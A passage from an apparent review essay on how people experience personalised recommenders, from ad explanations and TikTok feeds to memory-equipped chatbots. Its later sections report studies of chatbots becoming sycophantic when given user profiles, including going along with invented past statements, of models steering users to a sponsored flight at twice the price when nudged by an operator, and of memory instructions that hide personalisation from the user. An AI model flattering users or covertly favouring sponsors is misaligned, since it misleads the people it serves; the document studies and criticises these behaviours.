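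People also care where data came from. Kim, Barasz and John compare what people expect online with what they expect from friends. A woman might tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight, but she would object if one of them told the other, or if a friend guessed it and said so. When 149 people rated 30 ways of choosing advertisements on Facebook, they accepted the use of data from the same website more readily than data from other websites (4.58 against 3.05 out of 7). They also preferred the use of facts that users had stated to facts that the company had inferred (4.08 against 3.11).

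Two experiments tested whether these views affect interest in a product. In one, 449 people browsed films and then saw an advertisement for an invented bookshop. In the other, 348 people filled in a short profile and then saw an advertisement for an art gallery. In both, the researchers varied the explanation beside the advertisement. In the bookshop experiment, they also varied where people browsed, so people whose explanation mentioned clicks on another website had browsed the films on a separate site.

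| Explanation | Interest in the bookshop (out of 7) | Interest in the gallery (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| Clicks on this website | 3.56 | – |
| Clicks on another website | 2.83 | – |
| Information you stated | – | 3.10 |
| Information we inferred | – | 2.52 |

Disclosing an unpopular practice reduced interest, while disclosing an acceptable one made no significant difference compared with giving no explanation. Boston University's *Can online ad transparency enhance ad effectiveness?* describes two field studies by the same researchers in which disclosing an acceptable practice did increase clicks, but both ran on loyalty-programme websites that people already trusted. Companies therefore have a commercial reason not to explain practices that users would reject.

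Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019), in *How Can They Know That?*, studied recommendations instead of advertisements. They asked 171 people to imagine nine situations and rate from 1 to 5 how creepy each recommendation would feel. In one, a person searches for a film on a computer and hours later finds it at the top of a streaming app.

| What was notable about the recommendation | Health | Hotels | Films |
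| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clear reason for it | 3.71 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| It matched the person's needs exactly | 3.35 | 2.61 | 2.64 |
| It appeared on a different platform | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.54 |

People found an exact match much creepier for health than for hotels or films, so accuracy seems to disturb them mainly when the subject is sensitive. They found recommendations with an unclear reason creepy in all three areas. But each score is for a single imagined situation, and different wording might have changed it.

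Moving data between platforms was the least creepy feature in one study, yet it clearly reduced interest in the bookshop in the other. The two studies probably measured different reactions. Someone who is shown a film she searched for that morning isn't mystified, because she can easily work out why it appeared. But she may still disapprove when a company tells her that it tracked her on another website. If so, explaining a recommendation can make it less mystifying but also lead people to disapprove of it.

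### Recognised and left out on TikTok

An advertisement reveals one inference about a person, but a feed can reflect their identity over hundreds of videos, and many people enjoy that. Simpson and Semaan (2021) interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users for *For You, or For "You"?* and found that the feed both affirmed and violated their identities.

University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok* gives examples from a later paper by the same team, which also reports 16 interviews, possibly with the same people. Ellen Simpson, who led the research, describes the pleasant side as an "'Oh, I'm seeing me' moment". But a Black student who wanted to see people like herself found her feed was "basically white, gay TikTok". An Indigenous woman enjoyed videos by people from tribal communities, but watching them also brought her videos of people appropriating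 her culture. Participants felt that one stray click could change their feeds, so they could never relax.

The student's experience need not have been intentional. A recommender can overlook a small group's tastes by accident, as in the earlier example of poetry readers on a book site. *We're not all construction workers* (2024), based on interviews with 19 people in English and Spanish, calls TikTok's effect on Latino identity "algorithmic compression". The title refers to one of the resulting stereotypes.

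Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2021) found that TikTok users resisted what they saw as suppression of content about their identities. Some also felt harmed when the feed matched their identity too closely. The same community could therefore complain about seeing both too little and too much of this content.

It is hard to tell from users' reports of censorship what TikTok did. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) points out that users often say "the algorithm" to mean both the recommender and the moderation system, which removes videos. Creators can usually tell when a video has been removed, but it would take an audit to find out whether a video got few views because the recommender suppressed it or because people weren't interested.

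Recommendations that recognise someone's identity can also put them at risk. The Advocate reports on interviews about "algorithmic outing" in which some people feared that recommendations based partly on location would expose identities they weren't ready to share. Others had found nearby LGBTQ+ communities through such recommendations.

### Users against "the algorithm"

People who feel that a feed has put them in a category may respond by insisting that they differ from the software. Researchers examined this in six focus groups with 33 people in Milan between April and July 2021. They call this "othering", in which users treat "the algorithm" as a character with its own aims and describe their own choices in opposition to it.

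A kindergarten teacher complained that she searched for teaching material and got none, but "got pestered" after watching a television dating show once. Another participant typed in what they wanted to see instead of accepting recommendations. A third avoided liking or commenting, preferring "seeing without touching", but stayed on social media because public debate now happens there. Avoiding likes and comments may protect less than it seems to, since many feeds also base recommendations on how long people look at a post.

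Other participants viewed the algorithm more favourably. One drew it as a mirror and called it "my double self", and another thought it would be a pity to lose its advantages. Participants also tended to assume that everyone's feed resembled theirs. One believed conspiracy theories were spreading "exponentially" on Facebook, though this may have been truer of that person's own feed than of Facebook as a whole.

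The researchers conclude that othering gives users a sense of agency but ends in resignation, because most accept the platforms' commercial aims as unavoidable. But the method may have encouraged othering, since the researchers asked all participants to draw an algorithm and list the qualities it should have. They also recruited through a museum, and the participants were better educated than average.

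Minna Ruckenstein's book *The Feel of Algorithms* (2023), based on interviews in Finland, helps explain why people can seem so inconsistent. It describes three "structures of feeling", a term from the critic Raymond Williams for emotional patterns that many people share. The dominant one is pleasure in what algorithms make possible, and the oppositional one is fear and frustration about surveillance. The third, which is still emerging, mixes good and bad feelings and often takes the form of irritation. One reviewer, Ai Hisano, doubted that this mixture was new and suggested it may always have existed. Mixed feelings are hard to measure in surveys, because someone who both enjoys her feed and fears it may give the same middling score as someone who doesn't care.

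### Can a recommender help people to be themselves?

In the philosophical paper *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) draws on two components of authenticity to argue that recommenders both strengthen and weaken people's capacity to be authentic.

*Volitional alignment*, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint lacks it. According to Brown, recommenders undermine alignment "by design" because they learn from behaviour, which doesn't reveal what people endorse, as in the potato chip example.

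Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that people use social media more than they would choose to. In the experiment, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them until the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. This is good evidence of a self-control problem, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking. Behaviour is still some guide to what people want, since Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm chose.

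Recommenders might help people understand themselves. People learn about themselves from others as well as by introspection, and a feed can show them who behaves like they do. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them what is in their minds stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that House treated Netflix's recommendations as a reason to ask herself a question, rather than deferring to them. Doyle accepts that the objection applies only to pure deference.

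Opacity is a more serious objection, because it applies even to people who think carefully. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees videos aimed at conservative Muslim women, decides that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her family. She actually gets the videos because of where she lives, so her folk theory of the feed has misled her about herself. Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, also criticises stories that credit TikTok with revealing people's sexuality, because they emphasise the technology and neglect everything else involved. A person who is already wondering about her sexuality may linger on certain videos, and the feed then shows her more of them.

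Brown agrees that opacity is a problem and concludes that recommendations must come with explanations. "Users like you watched this" wouldn't help Farah unless it told her whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. More user control could also limit discovery. House, for example, would probably never have asked for the series that made her think. Brown therefore suggests that a service could tell a user that she often engages with content popular in the LGBTQ+ community and ask whether she wants more.

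That message would reveal a sensitive inference, and the gallery experiment suggests that people dislike learning about much milder ones. For someone who shares a screen, it could also reveal the inference to others. A safer version might let her ask what the system has inferred, so she could choose when and where to find out.

### "Mysterious" and "manipulative"

In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, Ruohonen (2023) analysed 2,863 responses to a European Union consultation on the Digital Services Act, held from June to September 2020, and found much harsher views. Respondents called recommendations mysterious, creepy and frightening, and some said the systems manipulate people. Several believed their phones were listening to them.

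Many of the same respondents' complaints were about bad recommendations, not uncannily good ones. People who worked in alcohol treatment kept getting advertisements for alcohol. Another respondent's mother, who was dying of cancer, received a stream of advertisements for miracle workers and coffins. People can evidently feel watched without feeling understood, in which case they have given up their data for recommendations that have little relevance to them.

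Ruohonen's conclusion that Europeans have generally negative opinions of recommenders is broader than the sample can support. Anyone could respond, and respondents included citizens, campaign groups, businesses and technology companies from outside Europe. People with a grievance had more reason to take part than people who were content. One of the two questions about recommenders was what measures were "necessary", which assumes that some were. Identical answers about disinformation also suggest an organised campaign.

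Ruohonen counted 583 answers saying that people could not find enough information about why they saw a recommendation, and 58 saying that the information was at least partly sufficient. The 583 make up only about a fifth of all the responses.

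## Does the experience change when the personalised system is a chatbot?

A feed usually chooses items before its user asks for anything. A chatbot built on a language model answers a request, so a user can ask for a short, funny heist film to watch with her father, details that her clicks would never reveal. She usually gets one or a few titles, each with a reason, instead of a page to look through. The chatbot may also draw on what she said in earlier conversations.

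### From a request to a recommendation

*Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems* (Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues, 2023) divides a recommendation dialogue into three stages: collecting preferences, recommending, and giving feedback and explanations. A chatbot with a memory adds steps that the user mostly can't see.

| Step | What happens | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
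| Request | She types what she wants | Everything |
| Added context | Software puts text about her in front of the model, such as a summary of past chats | Usually nothing |
| Selection | The model picks films from what it learned in training or from a search | Only the films it names |
| Reply | The model writes a reason for each film | The reason, which may not be the real one |
| Follow-up | She objects that a film is too violent, and the model suggests another | The new suggestion |
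| Storage | Software may save a detail for next time | Whatever the service chooses to show |

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how the second step can work. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had a language model summarise each day's conversation and record specific details about the person. The software added this summary to the chatbot's instructions the next day. Those instructions asked for "subtle" personalisation and told the model not to state directly that it had the summary. This probably makes the conversation more natural, but someone told that the library is a good place to study can't tell whether the chatbot knows she likes quiet places or says this to everyone.

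As Hulstijn and colleagues point out, a dialogue also has no menu showing the user what she can do next. She may therefore never think to ask for a recommendation that ignores her history.

### A questionnaire for conversations

ResQue, the general questionnaire for recommenders, has no questions about conversation. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) added questions in *CRS-Que* on qualities such as understanding, response quality and humanness. They tested the extended questionnaire on two conversational recommenders, one for exploring music and one for buying a mobile phone, and report that both studies supported its validity and reliability.

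In an earlier version from 2021, *Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems*, Jin, Chen and colleagues analysed answers from 173 people who had used a music chatbot to find five favourite songs.

| Quality | A sample item | Number of items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | "The music chatbot understands what I say" | 1 |
| Adaptability | "The music chatbot adapts continuously to my preferences" | 3 |
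| Response quality | "Most of the chatbot's responses make sense" | 4 |
| Attentiveness | "The music chatbot is interested in what I am saying" | 1 |
| Rapport | "The music chatbot is warm and caring" | 5 |
| Humanness | "The music chatbot behaves like a human" | 1 |

In the 2021 model, people who felt that the chatbot understood them and adapted to them also felt more in control. Those who felt more in control trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were keener to use it again. None of the conversational qualities was directly linked to trust or satisfaction. Rapport and humanness did not matter for people's intention to use the chatbot, so these results gave designers little reason to make it friendlier.

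That conclusion is shaky. The study measured 12 of the 19 constructs, including trust, with only one question each. Everyone used the same chatbot once, for a task that took about 20 minutes including the questionnaires. The researchers also left out statistically significant paths that they thought made no causal sense, so the published diagram is simpler than the data. The chatbot predated ChatGPT, and people might respond differently to the humanness of a much more fluent one.

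To find out what conversation adds, researchers would need to recommend the same films, with the same reasons, on an ordinary page and in a chat. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a rougher comparison, between film recommendations from a robot and from a smartphone. People enjoyed the robot more but also found it more irritating, and they trusted it less (3.45 against 3.75 on a five-point scale). Overall satisfaction was about the same. A robot has a body as well as a conversational manner, so this is weak evidence about chatbots on a screen.

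*User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) is a three-week diary study of people setting up their own music recommenders in ChatGPT. They could start, for example, by giving their age and occupation or by listing five favourite songs. A diary study suits a system that each person can set up differently, but it can't show whether people would prefer a conventional recommender.

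### What users know about a chatbot's memory

ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from one conversation for use in others. OpenAI's documentation describes memories as details users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but also states that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of participants' stored memories had been saved without a detectable request. The researchers looked for phrases that signal a request, so they may have missed indirect requests, but these could hardly account for most of the 96%.

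*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) identified four common views of how chatbot memory works. Some participants thought it lasted for only one conversation, some thought it was part of the model's training data, and some saw it as an active way of processing information. Many admitted that they didn't understand it.

Some users act on the first of these beliefs by starting a new chat to "reset" a chatbot that is stuck on a bad instruction. The new chat starts without the earlier conversation, but anything saved to memory can come back. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive disclosures stay within one chat. Someone who mentions an illness while asking about a prescription might therefore be surprised when the illness affects a holiday recommendation in another chat.

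The finding that users know little about what a feed collects seems to carry over to chatbots. But while some people overestimate data collection, suspecting their phones of listening to them, a chatbot user may underestimate it, wrongly assuming that something she tells the system won't be kept.

### Does personalisation win people's trust?

Akbulut and colleagues tested the effects of personalisation on 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from their answers to a long survey.

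The memory and survey groups rated their chatbots as more personalised than the control group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But they felt no closer to the chatbot than the control group did, and found it no more competent or useful. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose in every group over the five days, so a company that tested only a personalised chatbot could easily have mistaken the effect of familiarity for an effect of personalisation.

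Participants did not find the personalised chatbots creepier either. In earlier research, by contrast, people responding to imagined situations often found an exact match to their needs creepy. One likely reason for the difference is that the chatbots used only what people had told them, and people accept the use of stated information more readily than the use of inferences. The participants had also agreed to join a study that asked for personal details.

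After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The wording of the chatbots' instructions on how to personalise explains this better than Akbulut and colleagues' suggestion that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, only the same instructions as the survey group's chatbot. The researchers partly acknowledge this explanation in a footnote.

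The chatbot's memory may have led people to reveal more. The memory group averaged 3.34 personal disclosures per session, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Disclosures also rose faster in the memory group, although its members didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than others did.

These measures cover only parts of trust, such as perceived competence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust separately in an experiment where people could side with experts or move away from them after talking to a chatbot. Between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection, whichever style of chatbot they used. Only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted such shifts (β = 0.21). This fits the camera study by Wang and Benbasat, where willingness to depend on the advisor was more closely related to perceived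 competence than to perceived integrity. Both results are correlations.

### Does personalisation make a chatbot more agreeable?

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with the user, such as accepting a false claim or praising a bad plan. A chatbot that knows a user's opinions has more opportunities to agree with them.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots give more agreeable advice when they have a user's past conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without these conversations as context, and another model judged how agreeable the advice was.

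| Model | Change in agreement with a memory profile of the user |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the full conversations (+25%), but also when given invented conversations unrelated to the user (+15%). Some of the increase may therefore come from being given any conversation at all.

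The students also rated political explanations by two of the models. They rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, when the model had correctly inferred their politics. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong or the matter is doubtful, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree with an invented user, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude 4.5 Haiku, 4.5 Sonnet, 4.6 Sonnet and 4.6 Opus), Google (Gemini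 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Meta (Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) and xAI (Grok-4).

The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. Agreement rose in every model, though by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

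The result comes from a stress test and doesn't estimate how often chatbots flatter real people. The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular invented user, and a profile may sometimes make a doubtful claim about that user's life more believable. The study tested newer models than Jain's did, but the companies have since released others that neither study covers.

Memory also gives chatbots a new way to be sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personalised chatbots, includes questions about memories that don't exist. If a user says, "As I told you, I hated that director's last film", but she never told the chatbot this, a sycophantic chatbot will respond as if she had.

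Users may reinforce such behaviour, much as their clicks shape a feed, because companies train models on people's choices between answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of such choices and found a small preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. The rest were ties. When users made unjustified moral claims, the gap grew to 23 percentage points. It disappeared in a dataset designed to capture the values of people in five countries, so the bias depends on who is asked and how.

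There is less evidence that agreement makes people more trusting. Jain's and Bhattacharjee's measures of agreement came from models, not from users' trust ratings. Jain and colleagues do cite an experiment in which agreeable answers increased trust, but only when the chatbot was less friendly.

### Advertisements in the answer

Google extended adverts in AI Overviews, the generated answers in its search results, to desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). By August, ChatGPT was showing adverts for 25–30% of commercial queries in a marketing firm's test of 50,000 prompts (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). The adverts appear on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine in *Understanding the beginning of advertising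 on ChatGPT*.

Some people worry about advertisements in chatbot answers. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 56% expected them within a year. More than a third of comments about concerns mentioned trust and objectivity, and about a fifth of participants worried about false claims about the advertised products. One participant feared "hidden advertisements" that people would miss because they trust AI. The survey was small and took place before ChatGPT carried any advertisements.

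The fear has some support. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, mention an earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 179 people often failed to notice advertisements in a chatbot's answers. In their own study, annotators made 18,576 judgements comparing versions of the same answer with an advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. They generally liked a version less when the advertisement was easier to see, and a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference towards putting it at the end. The annotators were asked about the advertisement, so the study can't show whether ordinary users would notice it.

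Ai and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. So a company can't safely use a chatbot to find out what its users think of advertisements.

In these tests the answer itself stayed the same, but a company could also instruct the model to favour a sponsor, which would be much harder to spot. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently encouraged by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The test doesn't show whether any company gives such instructions.

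Users can resist sponsored recommendations if they know how, but those who don't suspect anything have no reason to try. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that a user could add to a prompt. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, asking for a table can work, presumably because it puts the cheaper flight next to the more expensive one.

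### Findings that still need testing in conversation

Other findings about feeds may apply to chatbots, but the studies above don't test whether they do. Placebo sliders slightly raised satisfaction among people who used them. A chatbot that replies "Got it, no more horror films" might also raise satisfaction even if its later suggestions didn't change, and the reply could be more convincing than a slider. Researchers could test this by giving some users a chatbot that acknowledges such requests but doesn't store them.

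Fairness to providers could also become a bigger problem. A list of ten films can include seven blockbusters and three small films, but a single recommendation has to be one or the other. A chatbot could still match the mix of a user's tastes over many conversations, but only if the system keeps track of what it has already recommended. If it names the same well-known film to everyone who asks for a heist comedy, the other films get no exposure, and users have no second row of suggestions to browse.

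Engagement would be harder to interpret too. On ClipClub, people who browsed less tended to think the recommender worked better. In a chat, ten further messages might mean the user is enjoying a discussion of films or that she has rejected nine suggestions. Her words would often show which, so a company could learn more from a conversation than from clicks if it read the messages instead of just counting them.
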